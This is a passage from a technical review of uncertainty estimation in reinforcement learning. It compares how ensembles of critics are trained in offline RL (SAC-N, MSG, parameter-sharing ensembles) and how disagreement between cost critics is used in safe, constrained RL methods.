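| Task and number of transitions | SAC-N | Worst single critic | Ellipsoid, ensemble | Ellipsoid, epinet | Policy that collected the data |
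|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 1,000 | 76 | 74 | 79 | 77 | 90 |
| CartPole, 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 | 69 | 74 | 97 | 97 | 89 |
| LunarLander, 100,000 | 98 | 100 | 104 | 106 | 89 |

With 1,000 transitions, the ellipsoid made a large difference in LunarLander but very little in CartPole, where every learned policy did worse than the one that had collected the data. The version that uses the worst single critic also accounts for how values vary together, but it gained only five points over SAC-N in LunarLander, so joint uncertainty cannot explain most of the ellipsoid's improvement there. The paper suggests that in its tabular tasks a 90% ellipsoid helps by excluding outlying critics, and the same may be true here. The epinet version computes the ellipsoid directly instead of estimating it from an ensemble. It took 0.10 seconds per training epoch in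 LunarLander, compared with 0.35 for SAC-N.

ERSAC trains all its value functions on one target, so nothing in the basic loss stops them from becoming identical, which would remove the uncertainty estimate. Its developers acknowledge this weakness. Early stopping or a prior function is needed to keep the value functions different.

The paper also compares the two approaches to offline learning on five Atari games, with three seeds. Averaged over the games, SAC-N scored 52, while CQL, IQL and the epinet version of ERSAC each scored 64. The epinet version was ahead in *Seaquest* and *Hero*, but by less than the variation between seeds. CQL and IQL beat SAC-N in all five games, even though they used published settings that were not tuned for these data. SAC-N's advantage over CQL on the simulated robots in D4RL therefore did not carry over to learning from images.

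### When the agent can act again

The best degree of pessimism can change once an agent trained offline starts to act. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the most pessimistic policy did best when the task stayed the same, while the most optimistic one did best when the task's dynamics and rewards changed. Its method therefore trains a pool of policies offline and chooses among them at every step. However, it measures the uncertainty of a learned environment model rather than of Q-values.

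## MSG: whether the members of an ensemble should learn from shared targets

SAC-N, EDAC and ERSAC train all their critics towards a single target. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) found that this was the most common choice for pessimistic ensembles, and argues that it is a mistake. A shared target removes the critics' disagreement about future returns, and the lower bound computed from them can even be too high. The paper's algorithm, Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG), gives each critic its own target, as Bootstrapped DQN does for exploration.

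### Two ways to train the same ensemble

Let $\bar Q$ and $\sigma_Q$ be the mean and standard deviation of the critics' estimates. With a shared target, every critic learns from the same pessimistic number:

$$y=r+\gamma\big[\bar Q(s',a')-\beta\,\sigma_Q(s',a')\big]$$

SAC-N does the same with the minimum in place of the bracket. With independent targets, critic $j$ relies on its own estimate of what comes next:

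$$y_j=r+\gamma\,Q_{\bar\theta_j}(s',a')$$

In both schemes the policy then maximises the lower bound $\bar Q-\beta\sigma_Q$. With independent targets, this is the only place where pessimism enters.

Suppose the data contain one step from $s_1$ to $s_2$ with no reward. In $s_2$ the policy takes an untested action that ends the episode, and two critics value that action at 2 and 4. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\beta=1$, training on the recorded step gives:

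| | Independent targets | Shared target |
|---|---|---|
| Values of the untested action in $s_2$ | 2 and 4 | 2 and 4 |
| Targets for the step from $s_1$ | 1.8 and 3.6 | 1.8 and 1.8 |
| Mean at $s_1$ after training | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Spread at $s_1$ after training | 0.9 | 0 |
| Lower bound at $s_1$ | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The lower bounds are equal, but the shared target puts the uncertainty in the ensemble's mean instead of its spread. An agent that declines tasks when its critics disagree would therefore not decline at $s_1$.

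The bounds differ when errors can cancel. Suppose $s_1$ leads to one of two equally likely next states, which the first critic values at 2 and 4 and the second at 4 and 2. With independent targets, each critic averages its two values to 3, so both give $s_1$ a value of 2.7. The shared target subtracts 1 in each next state before averaging, so it still gives 1.8. The first bound for the uncertainty Bellman equation was too loose for the same reason.

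### What the spread measures in a very wide network

Ghasemipour and colleagues make the difference exact for networks of infinite width, using the neural tangent kernel $\Theta$ from the section on UVU. Let $X$ be the recorded state-action pairs, $R$ their rewards and $X'$ the pairs that follow them under a fixed policy. The matrix

$$C=\Theta_{X'X}\,\Theta_{XX}^{-1}$$

contains the weights with which a trained network predicts values at $X'$ from the values it has learned at $X$. In each round of training, critic $j$ starts from its initial random function $Q_j^0$ and fits its current targets $y_j$ completely. Its values at the next pairs are then

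$$Q_j(X')=C\,y_j+D_j,\qquad D_j=Q_j^0(X')-C\,Q_j^0(X)$$

The term $D_j$ is what remains of the critic's random starting function after the critic has fitted the data. It is zero for a next pair that also occurs in the data.

With a shared target, $C\,y$ is the same for all critics, so they differ only in $D_j$. Their spread, computed separately for each pair, is $A=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[D_j^2]}$ after the first round, and further rounds do not change it. Networks trained by ordinary regression on any labels would disagree by the same amount. The spread therefore measures one-step novelty and is equivalent in this limit to the RND error.

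With independent targets, $y_j=R+\gamma Q_j(X')$. Substituting this repeatedly gives

$$Q_j(X')=S\,(CR+D_j),\qquad S=1+\gamma C+\gamma^2C^2+\cdots$$

The factor $S$ propagates each critic's leftover error back along the path the policy would take through the data. The spread of $S D_j$ across critics is the ensemble's measure of value uncertainty.

The lower bound $L$ under a shared target takes one more step. The target is $R+\gamma L$, so $L=C(R+\gamma L)-A$, which solves to $L=S(CR-A)$. With $\beta=1$, the two bounds are

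$$L_{\text{independent}}=SCR-\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(S D_j)^2\big]},\qquad L_{\text{shared}}=SCR-S\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[D_j^2\big]}$$

Independent and shared targets both start from $SCR$, the estimate without pessimism. With independent targets, the algorithm passes the errors back and then takes their standard deviation, whereas with a shared target it takes the standard deviation at each step and passes that back. If all entries of $C$ are nonnegative, the shared penalty is at least as large, because the standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations. This gap is the factor of $\sqrt H$ that separated novelty bonuses from value uncertainty in exploration.

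### How a penalty can become a bonus

Some entries of $C$ can be negative, so $S\,A$ can be negative. When $S\,A$ is negative, the shared "lower" bound lies above the estimate without pessimism.

A linear Q-function with standard normal starting weights is enough to show this. Two recorded pairs have perpendicular unit inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, and all rewards are zero. The pair after $x_1$ has input $-0.8\,x_2+0.1\,u$, and the pair after $x_2$ has input $v$, where $u$ and $v$ are unit vectors perpendicular to each other and to $x_1$ and $x_2$. No data constrain the value at $v$, so the critics' estimates there have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\beta=1$, the shared target for $x_2$ is $0.9\times(0-1)=-0.9$. For the pair after $x_1$, the critics' predictions then have mean $-0.8\times(-0.9)=0.72$ and a spread of only 0.1. The lower bound is therefore $+0.62$, although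 the data give no reason to expect a positive value. With independent targets, the mean is 0 and the spread is 0.73, so the bound is $-0.73$.

Ghasemipour and colleagues checked how easily this happens with linear models and random data. They generated 1,000 datasets, each with 25 transitions between randomly drawn states, and discarded those for which training could diverge. In 221 of the remaining datasets, the shared penalty turned into a bonus for at least one of the next pairs. This shows that the problem can occur, but it is weak evidence of how common the problem is in real tasks, which have more structure than random vectors.

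Independent targets cannot produce this error, because a standard deviation is never negative. The paper concludes that independent targets always give pessimistic estimates, but the estimates are pessimistic only relative to the ensemble's mean. If all critics overestimate an action by a similar amount, the lower bound can still exceed the true value.

The researchers also trained 64 small networks on a line of states from $-1$ to 1, with a reward at the right end and no data in the middle. The policy always moved right. With independent targets, the critics' estimates differed for states to the left of the gap, where the policy still had to cross it, and were similar for states to the right. This is the pattern value uncertainty should have. Shared targets gave a reasonable lower bound here, so the failure does not appear in every problem.

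A follow-up test is a reason not to rely too heavily on the theory. As the researchers made the networks wider in the way the theorem assumes, the spread became very small. Networks with a different scaling of weights and learning rates, which can still learn features at great width, kept the desired pattern. The useful uncertainty in practical ensembles may therefore depend on feature learning, which the theorem leaves out.

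### The algorithm and its results

MSG starts $N$ critics from different random weights and updates each with its own TD target. It then adjusts the policy to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[\bar Q(s,a)-\beta\,\sigma_Q(s,a)\big]$$

In the D4RL experiments, $\beta$ was 4 or 8. This is a large penalty, since it would take about 20,000 critics for the minimum of independent normal estimates to lie four standard deviations below the mean. But MSG applies it only when it updates the policy, while SAC-N applies its penalty in every target.

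The critics' loss also contains a term like the one in CQL, with weight $\alpha$. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that this term could be necessary for expert data, which contain no examples of poor actions, and for robots such as Hopper, where small deviations can be harmful. MSG is therefore not a pure test of pessimism from ensembles, although the best setting on some of the hardest tasks had $\alpha=0$.

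On the three D4RL robots, MSG was competitive with CQL, and raising the number of critics from 4 to 64 made no noticeable difference. The large gains came on AntMaze. The D4RL version gives a reward only near the goal, which is in the opposite corner of the maze from the start. In the recorded episodes, the robot runs along other paths, so the agent has to combine pieces of different episodes. The table averages the scores over two datasets per maze.

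| Maze | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 79.0 | 74.9 | 87.6 | 89.8 |
| Medium | 57.5 | 70.6 | 83.0 | 89.1 |
| Large | 15.4 | 43.6 | 52.5 | 72.0 |

MSG's margin over IQL on the large mazes is too large to be explained by random seeds, but tuning may explain part of it. MSG's score on each dataset is the best from eight settings of $\beta$ and $\alpha$, whereas the CQL and IQL scores are the published ones. The researchers could not reproduce CQL's results on AntMaze. Small ensembles were also more sensitive to the settings.

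A second benchmark, RL Unplugged, had nine simulated control tasks. MSG with 64 critics matched or beat the best earlier methods on all but one, a running humanoid, and its networks were about a sixtieth the size of theirs.

To test the targets, the researchers changed two lines of code. One variant used the shared lower bound and the other used the shared minimum. On AntMaze, both failed completely with 4 critics and with 64. On the three robots, the shared lower bound with four critics did worse than a single critic. According to the paper's main text, the shared minimum with four critics matched MSG on these robots, but according to an appendix to the preprint, it did much worse. With 64 critics, the shared minimum's scores fell substantially on 7 of the 12 datasets, while MSG's stayed the same.

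### Why a shared minimum still works for SAC-N

SAC-N nevertheless scored well on the same three robots. Tuning explains part of this, since An and colleagues chose the number of critics separately for each robot, whereas the comparison with MSG used the same two ensemble sizes for all of them.

The theory of pessimism also gives shared targets more support than *Why So Pessimistic?* suggests. The guarantee by Jin and colleagues requires only that the penalty cover the error of each update, so the ensemble's spread does not have to represent value uncertainty. In the linear example, the condition fails if the true values are zero, because a penalty of 0.1 does not cover an error of 0.72.

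Shared targets have more trouble with long tasks because the penalties add up. Suppose each step of a path adds an independent error of standard deviation $\sigma$, with a discount of 0.99. With independent targets, the total standard deviation is at most $7\sigma$, and MSG's penalty is $28\sigma$ or $57\sigma$. The shared minimum of four critics subtracts about $1.03\sigma$ at every step, which adds up to $103\sigma$. With 64 critics, the total is about $235\sigma$. In a large maze with a single reward at the end, a penalty of this size could easily outweigh the reward.

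Wen, Yu and colleagues (2023) reached a similar view from practice in *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness*. Their agent has ten critics, which learn from a shared minimum on the three robots and from independent targets on AntMaze. They argue that shared targets fail on AntMaze because too much pessimism keeps the agent away from the untested actions it needs. The extra caution does little harm on the simpler robots, they argue, because good policies there stay closer to the data. The arithmetic suggests that excessive pessimism is probably the cause of the failure on AntMaze, but neither they nor Ghasemipour and colleagues measured the penalties there, so accidental optimism remains possible.

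*Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses independent targets for AntMaze, on the grounds that diversity can collapse when critics share targets. An ensemble of four critics with a lower confidence bound scored at least 10 points higher than the method's simpler version on every medium and large maze dataset. This supports using an ensemble, but it doesn't show that independent targets helped, because the experiment had no version with shared targets. In the infinite-width analysis, the spread vanishes only at state-action pairs in the dataset and remains at other pairs.

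Shared targets remain in use. *Optimal Transport Q-Learning for Flow Policy Steering and Acceleration* (2026) trains ten critics on one target for OGBench, a newer offline benchmark that also includes ant mazes. It sets the penalty coefficient to only 0.5, and to zero in mazes with a humanoid robot. These small values fit the idea that a penalty in every target has to be weak when the task is long.

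### Ensembles that share parameters

With 64 separate critics, MSG trained at about a ninth of the speed of a single-critic version. That was affordable with small networks on one graphics card, but it would be expensive with large ones. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore tried three cheaper designs from supervised learning, all with independent targets:

- A multi-head network shares every layer except the last, which has one output per member.
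- A multi-input multi-output (MIMO) network takes $N$ copies of the input side by side and returns $N$ predictions, so that members can use different paths through the same hidden layers.
- BatchEnsemble gives each layer one shared weight matrix $W$ and each member two short vectors, $v_k$ and $s_k$, which rescale it. The member's weights are $W_k=W\circ(v_ks_k^\top)$, where $\circ$ multiplies matching entries.

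The table shows training speed relative to a single critic.

| Ensemble | 4 members | 64 members |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Multi-head | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| MIMO | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.72 | 0.29 |

BatchEnsemble saves more memory than time, because the policy update still has to run every member separately. On the three robots, it was the best of the efficient designs and came close to the established methods. On AntMaze, all three efficient designs were unreliable at both sizes and failed with most settings. They had two seeds per setting and the separate networks had five, but the gap was too consistent to be explained by the number of seeds. It may arise because members that share weights make the same errors.

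*Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Luu and colleagues; 2024 journal identifier, February 2026 preprint) later reused BatchEnsemble's rank-one construction. In a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, ten separate members need 655,360 weights, while the rank-one version needs 70,656. Unlike MSG, the method trains all members on a shared target, the minimum across the ensemble. It also rewards the policy for making recorded actions likely.

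Over 15 datasets from the three D4RL robots, with four seeds, the method averaged 83.6. PBRL, another ensemble method, averaged 74.4, and EDAC averaged 71.2 with ten critics on every task. But in the experiments of An and colleagues, which used more critics on Hopper, EDAC averaged 82.9 on the same 15 datasets and SAC-N averaged 82.5. The rank-one network therefore roughly matches the best large ensembles on these robots, which is a good result for the compute it uses.

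Nguyen and colleagues measured the savings relative to other methods, but did not time EDAC, SAC-N or MSG. On one Hopper dataset, an epoch took 17.8 seconds, compared with 32.4 for CQL and 103 for PBRL, and memory use was 0.97 GB, compared with 1.4 and 1.8 GB. Some of the speed comes from updating the policy only every second step.

The score depended heavily on the number of members, $K$. On a Walker2d dataset that mixes mediocre and expert data, it was 0.2 with two members, 92.9 with five, 112.8 with ten, 23 with fifteen and 0.4 with twenty. The average Q-value with twenty members was about minus two trillion. For independent critics, going from ten to twenty would increase the penalty per step only from 1.54 to 1.87 standard deviations, so the critics' training must have become unstable. The researchers chose $K$ by random search, which is hard to do with only recorded data. They did not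 test AntMaze, where BatchEnsemble had failed.

*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) saves memory by building on IQL. It trains several value functions with shared low-rank parts and divides their spread by a typical TD error on held-out transitions. The result determines how cautious the value estimate is in each state. All the value functions fit the same Q-network, so they share targets. Over nine datasets from the three robots, UNIQ averaged 85.2, compared with published averages of 81.6 for IQL, 83.5 for SAC-N and 92.9 for EDAC.

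UNIQ used 250 MB of memory, a tenth of the figure given for EDAC, but only UNIQ's figure is a full measurement. The ensembles' figures are estimates, 700 MB for SAC-N and 2,500 MB for EDAC, whereas An and colleagues found that SAC-N used more memory than EDAC on Hopper. On data recorded during a mediocre Hopper policy's training, UNIQ's reported mean score over three seeds is 101.6, but the first seed scored 59.3 in a separate test of the method's components. The other two seeds would have to average about 123 to produce the reported mean. Like the rank-one network, UNIQ has no AntMaze results.

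Separate critics may add proportionally less to training time as policies require more computation. *Entropy-regularized Diffusion Policy with Q-Ensembles for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a diffusion policy, which produces each action by removing noise in several steps. With five steps, 1,000 training updates on AntMaze took 9.5 minutes with two critics and 11 minutes with 64. With ten steps, the times were 12.4 and 13.9 minutes. *Noisy-Space Policy Gradient for Diffusion Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the benefit of extra critics levelled off at a modest number in two environments, so such agents may not need 64.

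## Disagreement between cost critics: value uncertainty in safe reinforcement learning

The offline methods treat all consequences as reward. If an action can also cause harm, such as a collision, somebody has to decide how much reward a collision is worth. Constrained reinforcement learning avoids this by giving every transition a reward $r$ and a separate cost $c\geq0$. One critic, $Q_r$, predicts future reward and another, $Q_c$, predicts future cost. The agent looks for the policy with the highest return whose expected cost stays within a limit $d$:

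$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\leq d$$

Most algorithms turn the limit $d$ into a penalty. They train the policy to maximise $Q_r-\lambda Q_c$, raising the multiplier $\lambda$ while the cost is above $d$ and lowering it towards zero while the cost is below. Cost critics learn by TD and make the same kinds of errors as reward critics. A policy that avoids predicted costs tends to choose actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

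### A familiar road to an unknown junction

Suppose a car has driven a quiet road 500 times without incident, but its route now continues through a junction it has never crossed. Although the road is familiar, the future cost of taking it is now uncertain. Five critics predict costs of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 15, with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 4.05. The cost limit is 10.

| Rule | Number compared with the limit | Decision |
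|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | take the road |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 11.05 | avoid it |
| Maximum | 15 | avoid it |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 2.95 | take the road |

The last rule suits an agent meant to explore. The right decision depends on why the fifth critic differs. It may have learned from a near miss at a similar junction, one missing from the other critics' data, or its training may have been unstable. The five predictions would look the same in both cases. If all five critics had wrongly predicted 5, every rule would have sent the car down the road.

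The critics can disagree about the road in this way only if each has its own target, as in MSG, but several recent safe methods use shared targets.

### Rare accidents and missing data

An expected cost under the limit still allows rare disasters. Many safe methods therefore limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost in the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. If $F^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a fraction $u$ of outcomes do not exceed, then

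$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F^{-1}(u)\,du$$

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a test maze that shows how CVaR differs from disagreement between critics. The short path costs 2, or 20 if a guard is there, which happens in 10% of episodes in one version. The long path always costs 4, and the limit is 5. The short path's expected cost of 3.8 is within the limit, but its CVaR for the worst 5% of outcomes is 20. More data will not lower this figure, and after enough trips all critics should agree on it. But at the unknown junction, the outcome may be deterministic. Each critic's CVaR would then equal its ordinary prediction, and only the disagreement between critics would show that data are missing.

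A single critic is enough to estimate CVaR if it predicts the whole distribution of costs. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) use one in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, and use an ensemble only for reward. Their algorithm had the lowest cost in 7 of 10 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot problems. They also prove that the error in CVaR is at most $\delta/\sqrt\alpha$, where $\delta$ is the root-mean-square error of the predicted distribution. For the worst 5% of outcomes ($\alpha = 0.05$), the bound is about $4.5\,\delta$. However, a single critic doesn't indicate how large $\delta$ is in an unfamiliar state. Training methods that make critics more varied can also make cost estimates worse. When Keswani et al. trained the cost critic with the noisy Langevin updates they used for the reward critics, its CVaR estimates became inaccurate and the agent violated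 the cost limit.

Earlier work on collision avoidance and driving had acted on ensemble disagreement. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2019), Lütjens, Everett and How used an ensemble of collision predictors to make a robot more cautious around pedestrians who behaved in unfamiliar ways. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2023) used the spread of returns to measure a simulated car's risk from chance at intersections, and disagreement between ensemble members to identify situations outside its training. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) instead applied CVaR to an ensemble of return distributions, which combines uncertainty from chance and from ignorance in one number.

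### Penalising disagreement during training

Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, add a penalty for disagreement to PPO. The policy learns to prefer actions with a high value of

$$\mathrm{norm}(A_r)-\lambda\,\mathrm{norm}\big(A_c+k\,\sigma_c\big)$$

Here $A_r$ and $A_c$ are the action's reward and cost relative to the average in that state, $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of five cost critics, and "norm" rescales each batch to mean 0 and variance 1. After training, the agent keeps only the policy, so unlike the agents in GoToDoor, it can't use disagreement to decline a task.

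The constant $k$ comes from Bachelier's formula for pricing options, which gives the expected amount by which a normally distributed quantity exceeds a threshold. Hou and colleagues set the threshold about 1.8 standard deviations above the critics' mean, so the mean cancels out and the penalty is $k\sigma_c$. The formula resembles CVaR, but it concerns the tail of the critics' predictions rather than the tail of possible accidents. With the default settings, $k$ is about 0.0022. For the road to the unknown junction, the penalty would be 0.009, compared with a predicted cost of 7.

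All five critics learn from the same target, $c+\gamma V_c(s')$, where $V_c$ is a separate value network. Their disagreement is therefore closer to a measure of one-step novelty than of uncertainty about long-term cost. Each critic also skips a random 20% of the data at every update. The skipped data changes each time, so a critic that goes through the data three times misses only about one transition in 125, and the skipping adds little lasting difference between the critics.

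The experiments covered three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and two walking robots, with five seeds and a million steps per run. The artificial cost combined a small penalty for large actions with a spike whenever the length of the observation vector exceeded 15. The table gives the return followed by the average cost per step for BCPPO and three of the six comparison methods. CPPO gives extra weight to the highest-cost episodes, while PPO-Lagrangian and CPO limit only the expected cost.

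| Task (cost limit) | BCPPO | CPPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal1 (0.65) | 17.4 / 0.12 | 17.1 / 0.02 | 18.8 / 1.46 | 25.1 / 1.12 |
| Button1 (0.65) | 15.3 / 0.15 | 14.2 / 0.18 | 14.8 / 1.00 | 20.4 / 1.05 |
| Push1 (0.65) | 0.72 / 0.10 | 0.19 / 0.13 | 0.41 / 0.44 | 0.31 / 0.69 |
| Hopper (0.016) | 773 / 0.012 | 607 / 0.008 | 3,498 / 0.089 | 2,341 / 0.013 |
| Ant (3.4) | 1,287 / 0.12 | 910 / 0.03 | 3,943 / 0.48 | 4,574 / 0.65 |

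The other three methods were FOCOPS, which also limits expected cost, a PPO variant with a distributional cost critic, and the risk-averse algorithm WCSAC. No method had both a higher mean return and a lower cost in the worst evaluation episodes than BCPPO on any task. That is a weak standard, since a very cautious method can meet it. On Ant, CPO incurred less than a fifth of the permitted cost, and its return was 3.6 times BCPPO's. On Hopper, CPO also stayed within the limit and had three times BCPPO's return. BCPPO's advantage is more convincing in navigation, where CPO exceeded the limit in all three tasks.

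The ablation does not show that the disagreement penalty reduced violations. Hou and colleagues trained BCPPO with and without the penalty for 500,000 steps on three tasks. The average cost in the worst evaluation episode was 0.41 with the penalty and 0.36 without it on Button1, and 0.52 with it and 0.55 without it on Push1. On Hopper, both return and cost were better with the penalty. These differences were all smaller than the variation between seeds. The penalty has no effect while $\lambda$ is zero, and in the main experiments $\lambda$ was positive in only 14% of policy updates. On Ant it was positive in 0.1%, so disagreement cannot explain the Ant result.

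The default penalty may have been too weak for a fair test. With a penalty 69 times as strong, costs in the worst episodes were lower on both Button1 and Push1, but the differences were again within the variation between seeds.

In a separate test, Hou and colleagues examined what the disagreement detects. They removed one region of the data, retrained the critics and compared them with critics that had lost the same amount of data at random. The probability that a state from the missing region had higher disagreement than another state rose from 0.59 to 0.75. When they chose the region a second way, it rose from 0.57 to 0.67. Disagreement therefore responded to missing data, but in the original agents its correlation with the actual error in predicted cost was only $-0.03$. One likely reason is that critics with a shared target also share its errors. When they retrained the critics on observed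 costs instead, disagreement tracked the error better in one of the two tests.

### Checking actions at deployment

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, use cost critics after training has ended. Their agent adapts to a new task by reading its record of earlier episodes, without changing its network weights. A shield compares the predicted cost of each action with $B$, the part of the cost budget that remains in the episode. It uses the highest estimate of four critics and reweights the policy's probabilities:

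$$w(a)=\pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\Big(-\big[\max_i Q_{c,i}(s,a)-B\big]_+\Big)$$

The bracket is zero if the prediction fits within the budget. Suppose the policy would take the road to the junction with probability 0.9 and a detour with probability 0.1, and all critics predict a cost below 10 for the detour. The highest prediction for the road is 15, which is 5 over the budget, so the shield multiplies the road's weight by $e^{-5}\approx0.007$. After rescaling, the probability of taking the road is about 6%. A shield that used the mean would leave it at 90%. The version in the experiments is somewhat more permissive, because it multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5 before the comparison.

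For robots with continuous actions, the shield samples eight candidates from the policy and reweights them. The critics all learn from the same target, which includes the higher of two randomly chosen critics' estimates. Uncertainty about later states can therefore raise all the critics' predictions instead of making them disagree.

The researchers tested the agent on 100 new tasks in each of five environments. In three of these, a dark grid world and two robot navigation problems, the agent could not see the goal or the hazards, which were near the centre of the map in training and near its edges in testing. The other two had walking robots with new target speeds. The base policy was SCARED, an existing method that learns to stay within a budget during training.

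| Environment | Return, SCARED | Return with shield | Cost, SCARED | Cost with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark grid world | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Ant | 248 | 324 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| HalfCheetah | 253 | 154 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

In the two robot navigation problems, the shielded agent at first had both higher return and higher cost than SCARED. After the first few episodes, its cost was 25% below SCARED's with the Point robot and 20% below with the Car robot. When Kwon and colleagues varied the cost budget, the shielded agent's average cost exceeded the budget only when the budget was near zero. Three other baselines, one that imitates the learning histories of safe agents and two that update their weights on each new task, either did not lower their costs consistently or lost too much return.

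An ablation in the dark grid world separates the effect of the shield from that of the ensemble:

| Version | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.81 | 2.00 |
| Shield with one critic | 0.77 | 1.24 |
| Shield with two critics | 0.84 | 1.36 |
| Shield with four critics | 0.90 | 0.92 |

A single critic, which cannot measure disagreement, provided about 70% of the reduction in cost. Using four critics instead of one reduced the cost by a further quarter and raised the return, although two critics had a slightly higher cost than one. This comparison is the best evidence in these papers that an ensemble of cost critics reduces harm, but it comes from one grid world. The number of critics also affects the training targets, so the gain may not come only from the shield's use of the maximum. The researchers did not test a shield that used the mean of the same four critics.

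They prove a result about the margin $m_t$, the remaining budget minus the predicted cost of the chosen action. If $m_{t+1}^*$ is the largest margin among the actions available at the next step, then

$$m_{t+1}^*\geq m_t-e_t-L\varepsilon$$

The term $e_t$ is the amount by which the critic's prediction falls short of the next cost plus the predicted cost after it. The term $L\varepsilon$ bounds the effect of errors in a learned model of the next state. If both terms are zero and the current margin is not negative, some action at the next step also fits within the budget. But errors accumulate, so an error of 0.05 per step could use up 10 units of cost in a 200-step episode.

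Kwon and colleagues state that the shield does not guarantee safety, partly because it may still choose an action that exceeds the budget. On HalfCheetah, it did so in 26% of decisions. In about a fifth of the decisions made before the budget ran out, none of the sampled candidates passed the check, and sampling 16 instead of 8 made no real difference. The highest estimate is not guaranteed to cover the cost either. It covered the cost more often than the mean estimate in three of the five environments and less often in the other two.

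Performance also got worse in long deployments. The navigation agents had trained on histories of about 20 episodes. When they ran for 100 episodes, the cost per episode with the Point robot rose from 1.7 at episode 20 to 11.5 at the end.

### Exploring within a cost limit

Caution can stop an agent from finding a safe solution. If it overestimates the cost of an unfamiliar route, it may never try the route and correct its estimate. In the guarded maze, a risk-averse agent sometimes took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues address this with ORAC, which is optimistic about both reward and cost while it collects data. It favours actions with a high value of

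$$\bar Q_r+\beta_r\sigma_r-\bar\lambda\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\bar q_c-\beta_c\sigma_c\big)$$

Each cost critic predicts the quantiles of the cost distribution. For every quantile, the agent takes the critics' mean $\bar q_c$ and subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation $\sigma_c$. It then averages these adjusted quantiles over the high-cost tail. The resulting estimate accounts for randomness in the cost through the quantiles and for epistemic uncertainty through the disagreement between critics. The weight $\bar\lambda$ rises when this estimate exceeds the cost limit. At each step, the agent shifts its action a limited distance in the direction that increases the whole expression, while its final policy stays risk-averse.

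ORAC builds on WCSAC, which limits CVaR but has no optimistic exploration. With ten seeds and a guard present in 15% of episodes, ORAC learned to take the safe long path in every run and WCSAC in 60% of runs. With a guard in 10% of episodes, ORAC learned it in 80% of runs and WCSAC in 30%. SAC with a limit on expected cost never learned the long path, because the short one satisfies that limit.

The benefit was smaller on harder problems. The table compares the two algorithms on two navigation tasks with a cost limit of 10. The risk level is the share of episodes, counted from the worst, whose average cost should stay within the limit.

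| Task and risk level | WCSAC return | ORAC return | WCSAC tail cost | ORAC tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, worst half | 33.8 | 34.2 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| PointGoal1, worst quarter | 32.1 | 32.8 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1, worst half | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| PointButton1, worst quarter | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 12.7 |

SAC exceeded the limit even on average, with mean costs of 15.5 and 19.7 on the two tasks. In CityLearn, a simulation of a building's energy use with random power cuts, ORAC improved the reward from $-1{,}418$ to $-1{,}299$. The average cost in the worst 5% of episodes was 703 for ORAC and 700 for WCSAC, both below the limit of 720.

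The ablations on PointButton1 show no consistent effect of the uncertainty terms. With $\beta_c$ at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the average cost in the worst half of episodes was 14.3, 9.6 and 10.3. With 2, 3, 5 and 8 cost critics, it was 9.9, 14.6, 9.6 and 14.1. Most of these settings used only four seeds. McCarthy and colleagues did not test optimism about reward without optimism about cost, so the contribution of disagreement between cost critics is unclear.

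ORAC aims for a safe final policy and does not limit the harm it causes while learning. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, add such a limit in their algorithm COX-Q. If the predicted cost is already above the limit, the agent explores only in directions that the critics predict will not raise cost or lower reward. Below the limit, it shortens its exploratory step when the full step would take the predicted cost over $d$:

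$$\eta^*=\min\Big(\eta,\;\frac{d-\bar Q_c}{g}\Big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the normal step size and $g>0$ is the rate at which the mean predicted cost rises along the step. If the five critics from the first example predict a mean cost of 7, the limit is 10 and $g=2$, the largest permitted step is 1.5. Because the rule uses the mean, the fifth critic's prediction of 15 does not stop the agent. In two of the three benchmarks, COX-Q also explores less when recent measured costs are above the limit, which gives some protection against wrong predictions.

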